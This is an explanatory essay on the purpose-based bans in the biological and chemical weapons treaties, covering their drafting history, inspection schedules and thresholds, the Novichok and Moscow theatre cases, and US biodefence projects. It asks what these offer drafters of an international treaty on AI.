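# Purpose-based bans on AI modelled on the chemical and biological weapons treaties

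## What it means to ban work by its purpose

A purpose-based ban prohibits work based on what it is for. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 both contain one. They forbid governments to make or keep germs and poisons for hostile ends, but allow the same materials for medicine, industry, research or protection against attack. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The two conventions are an obvious precedent for drafters of a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) to examine, because one AI system can also do both harmless and harmful work.

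The simplest way to write a ban is to name a thing. Under a law against flick knives, a police officer who finds one in a coat pocket doesn't need to ask what its owner planned to do with it. A ban can also name a measurement, as a speed limit does. A driver doing 70 where the limit is 50 has broken the rule, whatever the reason. Both are object-based bans, because they depend on what a thing is or measures, whatever its owner intends. A purpose-based ban depends on what the person means to do. For example, anyone may own a crowbar, but in English law a person who takes one out in order to burgle a house commits an offence even before trying to break in.

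A manufacturer can get round a flick-knife law by making a blade that opens with some other mechanism. A speed limit is easy to enforce, but it restricts careful drivers as well as reckless ones, and someone has to revise it when cars and roads change. The crowbar rule avoids these problems because it covers tools that nobody has invented yet and leaves builders alone. But a burglar's crowbar looks the same as a builder's, so the police have to find out what the person carrying it meant to do.

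### The two treaty clauses

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention binds each member state "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" two sorts of thing. The first is microbes, other biological agents and toxins whose types and quantities "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic means preventing disease, as a vaccine does.) The second is weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes". The article does not use the word "intended", so a state with a warehouse full of anthrax needs a peaceful justification for the stock itself, not just professed good intentions. The article also does not mention using the weapons. But according to the International Committee of the Red Cross fact sheet *1972 Convention on the Prohibition of Biological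 Weapons*, the member states have regularly declared that use breaks the treaty, since nobody can use a weapon without first possessing it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless an exception applies. Article II(1)(a) defines chemical weapons as "toxic chemicals and their precursors" (the ingredients used to make them), "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

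The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. This includes chlorine, which German troops released near Ypres in April 1915 and which waterworks use to disinfect drinking water. A cylinder of chlorine at a waterworks is lawful because the operator means to disinfect water with it, but the same cylinder is a chemical weapon if its holder means to gas a village. The treaty's schedules list chemicals for inspection and do not determine what counts as a weapon.

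Both treaties forbid hardware because of its design, in addition to their bans based on purpose. The chemical treaty is strict here, covering munitions and devices "specifically designed to cause death or other harm" through toxic chemicals. Unlike chlorine, a shell built to scatter nerve agent has no legitimate use.

The phrase "general purpose criterion" comes from commentators and appears in neither treaty. Meselson and Robinson (2004), in *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons*, apply it to wording that prohibits activities with hostile intent and allows those with protective, prophylactic or other peaceful aims. Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in an introductory note to the Biological Weapons Convention, prefers "type/quantity/purpose" criterion, which is clumsier but more exact. The older name is unrelated to "general-purpose AI", a label for AI systems that can do many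 different tasks.

### Why the drafters chose purpose

Diplomats adopted the purpose test after other approaches had failed. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee on gas concluded that nobody could restrict the manufacture of any particular gas, because several war gases had large and growing peacetime uses. It also concluded that nobody could supervise the research that might discover new ones. According to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the subcommittee was ready to settle for a rule against gassing cities and other large groups of civilians. The American delegation got the conference to adopt a ban on any use of gas in war instead. The treaty never took effect because France objected to its limits on submarine warfare and refused to ratify it.

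In 1925, the United States tried again at a League of Nations conference on the arms trade, proposing to ban exports of gases "intended or designed for use in connection with operations of war". The French delegate wanted experts to define, if they could, which gases had no use in war and which could serve both war and peace. According to Zanders (2015) in *A Century of Chemical Weapons*, the experts reported that most of the substances were common materials which industry made in bulk, and that making medicines differed very little from making poisons for war. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) also describes a political obstacle. Under an export ban, a country with no chemical industry would have had no way to respond to a rival that had one. The delegates dropped the export ban and signed the Geneva Protocol, which forbids the use of gas and germs in war but not their manufacture.

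The fullest early statement of the reasoning is the League of Nations' *Report to the General Commission* (1932), which a committee of fourteen states submitted to the League's disarmament conference that May, forty years before the biological treaty. The committee wrote that chemicals "only become means of warfare through the use which is made of them". It refused to list substances by chemical composition, because its definition had to cover substances not yet discovered. It also refused to set a cut-off by degree of harm. Ranking the gases would be slow and difficult and would have to be redone repeatedly, and soldiers who could not tell a permitted gas from a forbidden one might wrongly accuse the enemy in good faith. The committee's definition instead covered any substance harmful to the human or animal body when the user's purpose is to injure an adversary.

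The Soviet delegation objected that the report dealt mainly with conduct in wartime, when the aim should be to stop preparation in peacetime. It wanted the conference to prohibit as many lethal substances and appliances as possible.

By November the conference had also taken up preparation. Its steering bureau sent the committee a questionnaire that covered all three kinds of ban. States could forbid items "exclusively suitable" for chemical warfare, cap each country's output and stocks, or leave manufacture free and forbid only the intention. The League of Nations' *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (1932) was discouraging about the first option, because most gas shells in the First World War had been shells of ordinary types and the committee's members knew of no means of firing or dropping gas that served only for gas. The bureau had already seen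 that intention would be hard to establish. It asked what facts intention could be deduced from and suggested some, including abnormally large output, abnormal stocks and government intervention in the running of production.

Britain's draft disarmament convention of March 1933, which Zanders reproduces, used both an object test and a purpose test. One paragraph banned appliances and substances "exclusively suited to chemical or incendiary warfare". The next covered those suitable for both peace and war, and banned making or possessing them only if done "with intent to use them" in breach of the treaty. The conference ended without an agreement, so the draft never took effect.

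The idea came back in July 1969, when Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The draft, reprinted in CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), already refers to agents of types and in quantities with "no independent peaceful justification". It would also have banned research aimed at producing them. The final Article I starts at development and does not mention research, an omission that matters in any field where most of the work is research. In November 1971 a minister told the House of Commons that the negotiated text covered much the same ground as the British draft but stemmed directly from a Soviet redraft tabled that March (Hansard, 1971).

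By the time of the chemical treaty, commentators were giving two reasons together for defining the ban by purpose. *New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention* (1994), an editorial in a bulletin that Meselson and Robinson edited, describes the purpose criterion as the heart of the convention because it covers toxic chemicals that nobody yet knows of and protects the legitimate uses of all the others. Delegates had faced the problem of peaceful uses in 1922, and the committee of 1932 had recognised that a list of chemicals would go out of date. Neither reason is specific to chemistry.

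### Why the question arises for AI

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Before training, the weights are random and the model produces gibberish. The developer's software then feeds it a stretch of text, has it predict the next word, compares the prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. The software repeats this across trillions of words, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. Any ability the model has in grammar or chemistry comes from the weights, not from rules or facts that a programmer typed in.

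Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller scale, that adapts an existing model to a task. A hospital might train a finished model on several thousand discharge letters to make it better at summarising a patient's history. An army could train a copy of the same model on intelligence reports to make it better at summarising what analysts know about a target. Both want the model to extract what matters from long, untidy documents. Often neither needs to fine-tune it, because written instructions are enough. An inspector who examined the original model's weights, the numbers that make it up, could not tell whether it was meant for medical or military use.

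AI regulators face a problem similar to the one the League's experts had with common industrial chemicals. A list of forbidden models would be out of date at the next release. A compute threshold, which limits the amount of calculation used in training, gives inspectors something to count, but it treats a model for cancer research and a model for weapons design alike if both took the same amount of computing. AI is harder to regulate in one respect. The drafters of the chemical treaty could define toxic chemicals by their common effect on living bodies and then attach the purpose test to that definition. The harms that people might do with an AI model, from forged documents to cyberattacks, have no such common effect.

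*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that many states asked for rules based on the application of AI, not on the technology itself, when the UN secretary-general collected views on military AI for a report in 2025. The 1932 argument has also come up in talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Most states there want to drop the word "lethal" from the working definition, partly because, they argue, lethality depends on how people use a weapon and is not a property of the weapon.

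Few international commitments on AI exist so far, and none made at the UN limits what AI a state may develop. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) found that coordination was confined to defining risks and setting voluntary standards. Bruun and colleagues report that the UN has since added a scientific panel and a dialogue on civilian AI, and that in December 2025 it adopted two non-binding resolutions on military uses, with the United States and Russia voting against both. A group of governmental experts has led talks on autonomous weapons since 2017, and its current mandate runs out in 2026. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention binds the states that join it, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it leaves out national defence and most research on systems not yet in use.

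Zanders argues that a purpose test could work for nuclear weapons only if states first outlawed their use. The drafters of the biological and chemical treaties could build on the Geneva Protocol, which had condemned gas and germ warfare decades earlier. No worldwide treaty yet forbids a particular use of AI, so the drafters of a purpose clause would have to get agreement on which purposes are wrong as well as on how to recognise them.

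## How quantities and lists make a claimed purpose checkable

Because a government can always claim that it keeps a toxic chemical for a peaceful purpose, the Chemical Weapons Convention also requires the type and quantity of the chemical to fit that purpose. Inspectors can check both by testing and weighing the chemical, even though they can't observe the government's intentions.

### The definition step by step

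Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of mustard gas. It is also used in water-based inks, dyes and plastics, according to *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), a guide for diplomats published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections. Suppose an ink company has a tank of it. Under Article II, every toxic chemical and precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as making ink.

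The exception applies only while the types and quantities of chemicals are consistent with making ink. If the company's recipes and sales account for two tonnes of a chemical a year and it holds sixty, its claim is doubtful, even if the managing director sincerely believes it. The type of chemical must also fit the purpose, so an ink company can't justify having a flask of the nerve agent sarin by saying it makes ink.

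*Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), says the definition of a chemical weapon combines the holder's intent with an "additional objective element", the types and quantities of chemicals, to protect against abuse of the intent element. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* uses the term "Principle of Consistency" for the requirement that types and quantities match the claimed purpose.

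This types-and-quantities test can disprove a claim of peaceful purpose but can't prove one. A few grams of a toxin could be for medical research or for murder, and if the holder intends murder, the toxin is a chemical weapon whatever the amount. The test is therefore most useful against a state that wants an arsenal, because an arsenal usually requires more poison than a laboratory would need.

### A worked example: chlorine

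Waterworks use a lot of chlorine, and the amount they need is easy to calculate. Suppose a plant supplies a town of 200,000 people with 50 million litres of water a day and adds 2 milligrams of chlorine to each litre. (These figures are invented but plausible.) It uses 100 kilograms a day, or about 36 tonnes a year, so three one-tonne drums would last a month. An inspector who multiplied the flow by the dose would see that this stock is consistent with treating water.

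Now suppose the store holds 160 tonnes. That would disinfect this town's water for more than four years, and it is roughly the amount the German army released at Ypres, according to the EUISS's *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*. The operator may have a good explanation. If the company also supplies forty other waterworks, for example, there will be contracts and delivery notes. Without such an explanation, the quantity doesn't fit the purpose and the exception doesn't apply.

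How the chlorine is packaged matters too. Suppose the operator has only the three tonnes it needs to treat its reservoir, but has moved it into small cylinders with tail fins and explosive charges. The cylinders would break the treaty's separate ban on chemical munitions. Because water treatment has no use for fins or explosives, they would also be strong evidence that the chlorine was meant as a weapon.

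All this assumes that somebody has a reason to visit the waterworks. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, written in April 2018 while the OPCW was investigating an attack on the Syrian town of Douma, puts world output of chlorine at more than 55 million tonnes a year. At that rate, industry makes another 160 tonnes about every minute and a half. The post concludes that no inspection system could work with such volumes. It adds that none of the treaty's negotiators expected chlorine to return as a weapon of choice. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists, so a company can make or store it without declaring it to the OPCW. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* leaves each government to decide what controls such chemicals need, such as reporting rules or codes of practice.

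### What the lists are for

Inspectors can't visit every building that contains something poisonous, so the Chemical Weapons Convention uses three schedules of chemicals to guide inspections. The schedules don't define what the treaty bans.

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sorts chemicals into three schedules, partly by danger and partly by how much ordinary industry needs them. Schedule 1 is for chemicals that states have used or developed as weapons, or could easily turn into weapons, and that have little or no peaceful use. It includes sarin, VX, mustard gas and the plant toxin ricin. Schedule 2 is for chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, that pose a significant risk but that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for those that industry may make in bulk. Phosgene, used as a choking gas in the First World War, is in Schedule 3 because manufacturers now use it to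 make plastics.

The treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the amounts that trigger a declaration or an inspection. The figures below are yearly amounts at a plant or site.

| Chemical | Example | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, for research or medicine | Sarin | 100 g | 100 g |
| Schedule 2, specially marked toxic chemical | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
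| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Amiton, a nerve agent | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Many pesticides | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals in total | Many solvents | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The less peaceful use a chemical has, the lower the threshold above which a company has to account for it. A hundred grams of sarin is a lot for a research laboratory, but a plastics factory can use a hundred tonnes of phosgene without raising suspicion. The thresholds are a rough version of the types-and-quantities test, applied in advance to whole classes of chemical.

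The *Verification Annex, Part VI*, also sets a national ceiling for Schedule 1 chemicals. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, and only in amounts that it can justify for those purposes. A state that makes them does so mostly at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously. A government that kept to these rules would struggle to equip an army with chemical weapons, and an inspector could check the vessels by measuring them.

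The one-tonne ceiling is an object-based limit, but it doesn't replace the purpose test. The OPCW warns that a few milligrams of VX can kill, and a tonne is a billion milligrams. A state with 900 kilograms of VX would be under the ceiling but would still have to show what medical or protective work could need that much.

The rules for Schedule 1 also come closest to having inspectors apply the test. At facilities other than the single small-scale facility, inspectors have to check that the amounts made and used are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose". Under Part VII of the *Verification Annex*, the owner of a Schedule 2 plant declares what the chemical is for, such as processing on site or sale to another firm. Inspectors then compare output with the declaration and check records for signs that someone has diverted the chemical to weapons.

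The checks are weaker for Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in bulk. Their producers also declare a purpose, but the *Verification Annex, Part VIII* gives inspectors one particular aim, to confirm that nobody at the plant is making a Schedule 1 chemical, and normally allows them 24 hours on site. They see the company's records only if the inspected state agrees that this would help. The site thresholds count production but not storage, so a firm that buys 500 tonnes of phosgene and makes none doesn't have to declare its site, although the government has to report national imports.

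Visits to Schedule 3 plants and to plants making unlisted chemicals share a yearly cap in each country. The cap is three plus 5 per cent of the declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. In a country with 1,000 such sites, inspectors can therefore visit at most 20 a year. The visits are also cooperative. The OPCW says its routine inspections check whether declarations are complete and accurate, without an investigative approach.

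### Novichok and the gap in the lists

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok. Novichoks are nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret. At the time of the attack, none of them was on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of controlled chemicals.

The Salisbury poison was nonetheless a chemical weapon under the treaty. It met the treaty's definition of a toxic chemical, which applies regardless of origin, and trying to kill someone with it is not a permitted purpose. The League of Nations committee of 1932 had refused to tie its definition to a list so that it would cover cases like this. According to The Trench, Russia tends to emphasise the schedules over the general purpose criterion, and this has shaped its positions on Novichok and chlorine. If the schedules defined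 the ban, it would have covered neither the poison used in Salisbury nor the chlorine used in Syria.

The lists made a large difference to inspection. A research laboratory had to declare sarin, a listed chemical, if it made more than 100 grams a year. But a chemical plant that made 20 tonnes of a Novichok agent in 2015 would not have had to declare it under the *Verification Annex, Part IX*. The agent was an unlisted organic chemical containing phosphorus and fluorine, and plants had to declare those only above 30 tonnes, a threshold 300,000 times higher.

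Even if inspectors had come to the plant for some other reason, they might have missed the nerve agent because it was unlisted. Under the annex, inspectors are to look for Schedule 1 chemicals and may take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. An unusual ventilation system or a locked wing might still have made them suspicious, but the sampling rules didn't direct them to test for an unlisted agent.

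Another clause in the treaty's definitions does cover such a plant. A plant counts as a chemical weapons production facility if it was built or used to make a chemical that can be used as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country concerned. Plants with a capacity under one tonne are exempt. The government has to declare and destroy the facility. The clause applies the types-and-quantities test to a factory and needs no list. But it relies on the government to report its own weapons factory, which a government with a secret programme won't do.

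The treaty allows challenge inspections to detect secret programmes. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory at very short notice, and the other member may not refuse. However, the member that asks needs some idea of where to look.

In 2019 the member states changed the schedules for the first time since the treaty took effect in 1997. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), they added three families of nerve agents and one individual nerve agent to Schedule 1. Two of the families and the individual agent are Novichok-type compounds, and the third family is the chemically different carbamates. The OPCW (2020) confirmed in a note that the existing Schedule 1 declaration rules would apply to the new entries. A state that wants to make one of these agents for testing gas masks now has to declare the work, and the amount counts towards its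 one-tonne ceiling.

An entry for a family can cover many molecules because it names a common structure and lets certain parts vary. NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals* describes an OPCW reference work that lists 2,236 scheduled chemicals, 84 of them from the new Schedule 1 entries. But none of the families listed in 1993 included the Novichok agents, and governments didn't add them until more than two decades later, after an attempted murder. Throughout that time, Article II prohibited these agents as weapons without amendment.

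### Why quantity is weaker evidence in biology

The Biological Weapons Convention has the same test, but it has no schedules or thresholds, and no international body has the job of checking what a laboratory holds against its stated purpose. Member states are supposed to report each year on matters such as disease outbreaks, past weapons programmes and relevant laboratories. An attempt to add verification ended in 2001, after the United States withdrew its support (Edwards, Novossiolova and colleagues, 2022, *Meeting the Challenges of Chemical and Biological Weapons*).

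Even with inspectors, the amount would tell them less. A tonne of chlorine stays a tonne of chlorine, so someone who wants 160 tonnes has to make or buy 160 tonnes. Bacteria multiply. In a warm broth the common gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide about every twenty minutes, and at that rate one cell becomes a billion in ten hours. Many dangerous microbes grow more slowly or need living cells to grow in, but a small sample can still be the start of a large stock. A vial that is the right size for vaccine research is also enough to begin a weapons programme. (An AI model is harder still to measure in this way, because whoever holds the weights can copy them at will.)

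A government can keep a small, easily justified collection of microbes and put off growing a stockpile until it wants one. Finding no stockpile would therefore reassure inspectors only slightly. They would also have to look at the equipment for growing microbes in bulk, which vaccine manufacturers have good reasons to own.

A large stock of a biological agent is still incriminating. Edwards and colleagues recount that Britain stockpiled large numbers of anthrax-laced cattle cakes during the Second World War for use against Germany. No peaceful purpose could explain them, and their form was as incriminating as their quantity. Judging purpose by quantity also works better for toxins, the poisons that living things produce, than for living agents, because toxins don't reproduce. Both treaties cover toxins. Two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, are on Schedule 1 of the chemical treaty, which has a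 one-tonne ceiling.

For living agents, the kind of microbe is often better evidence of purpose than the amount. In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025) propose rating laboratories partly on whether they have high-risk agents without justification, particularly where a safer one would do. Another of their warning signs is a laboratory that can't justify how many samples it stores. They concede that someone would first have to define a justified amount, and suggest that a new scientific body under the treaty do this. Without a published threshold like the ones chemical inspectors can start from, biological inspectors would have to argue at each laboratory about whether the amount is justified.

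Their scheme combines this evidence with signs of poor management, such as missing safety plans and a refusal to accept audits, and places each laboratory in one of four tiers of risk. It isn't meant to prove hostile intent, which Bijl and colleagues regard as practically impossible to do, so a careless laboratory and a hostile one can end up in the same tier. The tiers may be good enough for deciding where to send investigators, but they don't show whether anyone has broken a treaty that bans activities based on their purpose.

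## How exceptions for permitted purposes are drafted

Comparing a stock of chemicals with its stated purpose only works if the treaty specifies which purposes are permitted. A drug company, an army and a riot squad can each have a use for a toxic chemical. Negotiators have to decide which uses to allow, and their wording of the exceptions determines what the ban covers.

### Lists, institutions and licences

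An exception can be drafted as a closed list or an open one. Suppose a landlord bans animals from a block of flats "except guide dogs". This closed list is easy to apply, but it keeps out a deaf tenant's hearing dog, which the landlord didn't consider. An open list, such as "guide dogs and other assistance animals", lets the hearing dog stay, but people will eventually disagree about whether another animal, such as a parrot kept for therapy, qualifies.

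The Chemical Weapons Convention uses both open and closed lists. Article II(9) permits only four kinds of purpose, but the first ends with the open phrase "or other peaceful purposes". The shorter list of permitted uses for Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, is closed. *The meaning of Moscow* (Fidler, 2005) cites the treaty commentators Krutzsch and Trapp, who concluded that nobody may use a Schedule 1 chemical for anything else, even something peaceful. A manufacturer who discovered a harmless industrial use for sarin would have to persuade governments to change the treaty.

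An exception can also depend on who does the work, or on whether an authority has approved it. The rule that confines most Schedule 1 production to one small facility per country partly works this way. The United States requires permission to work with dangerous microbes, and by June 2004 more than 300 facilities and 11,000 people had it, according to Tucker's *Biological Threat Assessment*. An inspector can check a permit in minutes, but it shows only that somebody trusted the holder. In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Tucker thought the quality of the powder suggested that the sender had experience in the country's biodefence programme. The FBI later blamed a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory.

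### The four permitted purposes

The first exception in Article II(9) of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical and other peaceful purposes. It has to be open-ended because chemists keep finding new uses for toxic substances, and the drafters could not list those uses in advance, just as they could not list future poisons. This breadth does little harm because peaceful activities such as making plastics don't involve poisoning people, and the types-and-quantities test still applies.

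The second permitted purpose is protection, which must be "directly related" to defence against toxic chemicals or chemical weapons. A laboratory may therefore make a small amount of nerve agent to test whether a gas mask stops it. The Biological Weapons Convention also permits "protective" purposes but does not require a direct link.

Armies may also use toxic chemicals for military purposes that don't depend on "the toxic properties of chemicals as a method of warfare". Hydrazine, a rocket fuel, is very poisonous, but a missile would fly just as well if its fuel were not toxic. This clause is the best drafted of the four because an engineer can apply it without knowing anyone's motives, by asking whether the equipment would still work if the chemical were harmless.

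The last clause permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Police fire tear gas because it hurts people's eyes and lungs, so this clause allows a use whose purpose is the toxic effect on unwilling people. Governments were still arguing about the clause nearly thirty years after they agreed to it.

### What counts as law enforcement

The treaty defines a riot control agent as an unscheduled chemical that quickly irritates or disables people and whose effects disappear soon after exposure ends. It does not define law enforcement. The 1994 editorial *New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention* asked, "Whose law? What law? Enforcement where? By whom?" Governments must declare which riot control agents they hold. The editorial found no such duty for other chemicals kept for law enforcement, so a government could keep even the names of those chemicals secret, along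 with any munitions for dispersing them.

The editorial traces the vagueness to a late compromise. The chairman's original draft permitted "domestic law enforcement and domestic riot control". Some states wanted to keep the restriction to domestic use and exclude uses like that of the tear gas CS in the Vietnam War. A minority wanted to allow disabling chemicals beyond ordinary policing, and one state needed to keep executing people with poison. Facing a deadline in August 1992, the diplomats agreed on a text in which "domestic" limits only riot control.

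On the evening of 23 October 2002, more than forty armed Chechen separatists seized the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), they held more than 900 people for three days, booby-trapped the building and stationed eighteen suicide bombers among the hostages. Early on 26 October, Russian security forces pumped a narcotic gas into the auditorium through the ventilation system. A few minutes later they stormed the building and shot most of the suicide bombers, who were unconscious.

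The operation freed more than 730 hostages. By the end of the year investigators had counted 129 dead, three of them shot. Odynova (2011), in *Strasbourg Awards Dubrovka Hostages $1.6M*, gives 130 deaths in the siege, and the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW* attributes 125 to the chemicals. The court attributed the discrepancies mainly to different counting methods and gaps in the records. Survivors and relatives told the court that rescuers had laid unconscious people on their backs, so that some choked, and that nobody had told hospital staff about the properties of the gas. The government replied that the care was adequate and that officers had injected hostages with naloxone, an antidote to opioids.

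Odynova reports that the court held the authorities were entitled to use the gas but had planned the rescue so poorly that they violated the hostages' right to life. The court ruled on human rights and did not decide whether the chemical treaty allowed the gas.

Most experts thought the Chemical Weapons Convention's exception for law enforcement covered the gas Russia used to end the 2002 Moscow theatre siege. The gas was probably a derivative of fentanyl, an opioid that acts on the brain, so it was not a riot control agent. Some lawyers argued that police may use only chemicals with the properties of riot control agents. Fidler rejects this for four reasons. First, the exception covers executions, which are not carried out with riot control agents. Second, the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon refers to toxic chemicals in general. Third, the treaty denies police the chemicals in Schedule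 1 but not those in Schedules 2 and 3, even though no scheduled chemical can be a riot control agent. Fourth, the other member states acquiesced in what Russia did. The last reason is the weakest, because governments may keep quiet about a hostage rescue without endorsing its legal basis, and Fidler concedes that one incident can't settle what the treaty means.

Fidler argues that the types-and-quantities test does limit police use of chemicals. If police can control neither the dose nor the conditions of exposure, the chemical is not of a type or quantity consistent with law enforcement, except in an emergency where lives are at risk and milder methods have failed. Fidler considers the theatre siege such an emergency. On this reading, the test that applies to a waterworks' chlorine also restricts how police may use a gas, but the government that wants to use the gas is the first to judge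 whether there is an emergency.

Whether a use is permitted depends on the setting as well as the chemical. The treaty allows police to use riot control agents such as CS, a tear gas, but forbids their use as a method of warfare. A government that keeps tear gas for its police therefore has a supply that its army could use. The UK government told the OPCW's thirtieth annual conference that Ukraine had reported more than 11,000 Russian uses of toxic chemicals since 2022. It added that OPCW staff had confirmed CS in samples from several incidents but had not yet established who was responsible.

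### The 2021 decision

The treaty's first review conference, held about six months after the siege, did not address the problem. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation proposed that the second conference set up a working group to agree on what "law enforcement" meant and which chemicals were consistent with it. The member states never agreed on a definition, but they eventually ruled out one practice.

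The Chemical Weapons Convention's member states adopted the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) at their annual conference on 1 December 2021. Under this decision, spraying people with chemicals that act on the central nervous system is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The OPCW's scientific advisers had warned that such aerosols can have a very low margin of safety, because they spread unevenly, people react differently and the user needs a fast effect. For example, a cloud strong enough to knock out a gunman at the back of a theatre can stop the breathing of a child near the vent.

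The decision covers aerosols but not injections, and it does not affect medicine or the other permitted purposes. The conference asked the advisers to keep reviewing the subject because the decision rests on the current state of science.

The proposal had 52 sponsors (OPCW, 2021). Eighty-five states voted for it, 10 voted against, including Russia and China, and 33 abstained. The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) lists 152 participating states, so another 24 did not vote. According to The Trench, a decision of substance needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and abstentions don't count. The proposal therefore passed with 89 per cent of the votes that counted, though only 44 per cent of the treaty's 193 members voted for it.

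Russia's ambassador to Washington, Anatoly Antonov, argued that the OPCW's governing bodies may decide only by consensus. In a statement carried by the news agency TASS, he called the vote legally and practically meaningless and warned that it would encourage arbitrary readings of the treaty. He was wrong about consensus. According to Quinn's *OPCW*, a summary of the session, the chair delays a disputed vote for 24 hours to seek consensus, and if that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough. But Quinn records that several states abstained from votes at the session because there was no consensus, so the unease went beyond Russia's allies.

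Russia's envoy to the OPCW, Alexander Shulgin, instead criticised the decision for not specifying which chemicals it covers. He told TASS that about 10,000 could qualify, with uses in farming, medicine and elsewhere. A list would have given police forces more certainty but left the kind of gap that Novichok exposed.

Even the sponsors disagreed about the legal effect. The Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) says that the decision forbids such use. South Korea's delegate told the conference that it created no obligations and only recorded a common understanding. An amendment would have left less doubt, but a single vote against can block one. The US State Department said, in a statement quoted in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, that countries could no longer hide offensive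 work "under the guise" of law enforcement. Countries can still attempt this, but most of the states that took a side have now rejected that justification in advance.

### How far "protective" stretches

The word "protective" in the biological treaty caused a similar dispute. On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. Enemark tests them against the wording of Article I in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*.

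From 1997 to 2000, in Project Clear Vision, the contractor Battelle built bomblets of a Soviet design for the CIA and tested how well they dispersed harmless stand-ins for germs. In Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency assembled a small germ factory from equipment on open sale, to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The factory made two pounds of harmless bacteria that resemble anthrax, dried into particles small enough to inhale. Project Jefferson was a plan to make a gram or less of a genetically modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described in a journal in 1997, and to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.

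The Bush administration argued that all three projects complied with the treaty because their intent was defensive. The argument has some force, particularly for Jefferson, since a laboratory can't test a vaccine against a strain it doesn't have.

Critics replied that the exception for protective purposes covers only the germs and toxins in Article I's first paragraph, not the weapons and means of delivery "designed" for hostile use in its second. Enemark compares the bomblet to a rifle used to stir paint. The intention is peaceful, but the rifle is still designed to fire bullets. James Leonard, who led the original American negotiating team, explained that the drafters had made the second paragraph stricter so that countries could not build all the components of a weapon in the name of defence.

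The critics have the better case on Clear Vision. Government lawyers could answer that Battelle designed its copies for a wind tunnel, not for war, but that reading would make the second paragraph depend on intent too, which the drafters had avoided. Enemark judges the legality of Bacchus questionable at best because the factory could have made anthrax, even though the bacteria were harmless. Jefferson came closest to being permissible because the strain was already known and the planned amount was tiny.

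American officials may have relied on the US criminal statute that implements the treaty. The statute allows any biological agent, toxin "or delivery system" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Congress had thus extended the exception to delivery systems, which the treaty's drafters had excluded from it.

The meaning of "protective" also widened inside the government while the treaty's wording stayed the same. Tucker describes a 1975 White House memorandum that allowed work on masks, filters, detectors and vulnerability studies, but did not authorise creating new pathogens. In 1989 the head of the army's biodefence laboratory told the Senate that the treaty prohibited research to make microbes more virulent or easier to spread. But in February 2004 George Korch, deputy director of a new national biodefence centre, presented plans that included genetic engineering. He summarised the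 centre's tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse".

Enemark points out that the same words would describe a weapons programme. The following year, the State Department accused China of keeping parts of an offensive capability and cited published Chinese studies of how bacteria survive in aerosols. Tucker writes that if Iran had secretly run the three American projects, the United States would almost certainly have accused it of breaking the treaty. Observers who can't tell from the work whether it is defensive or offensive judge it by whether they trust the government doing it. The Soviet Union exploited this ambiguity by running a large weapons programme, Biopreparat, as a pharmaceutical complex that made vaccines.

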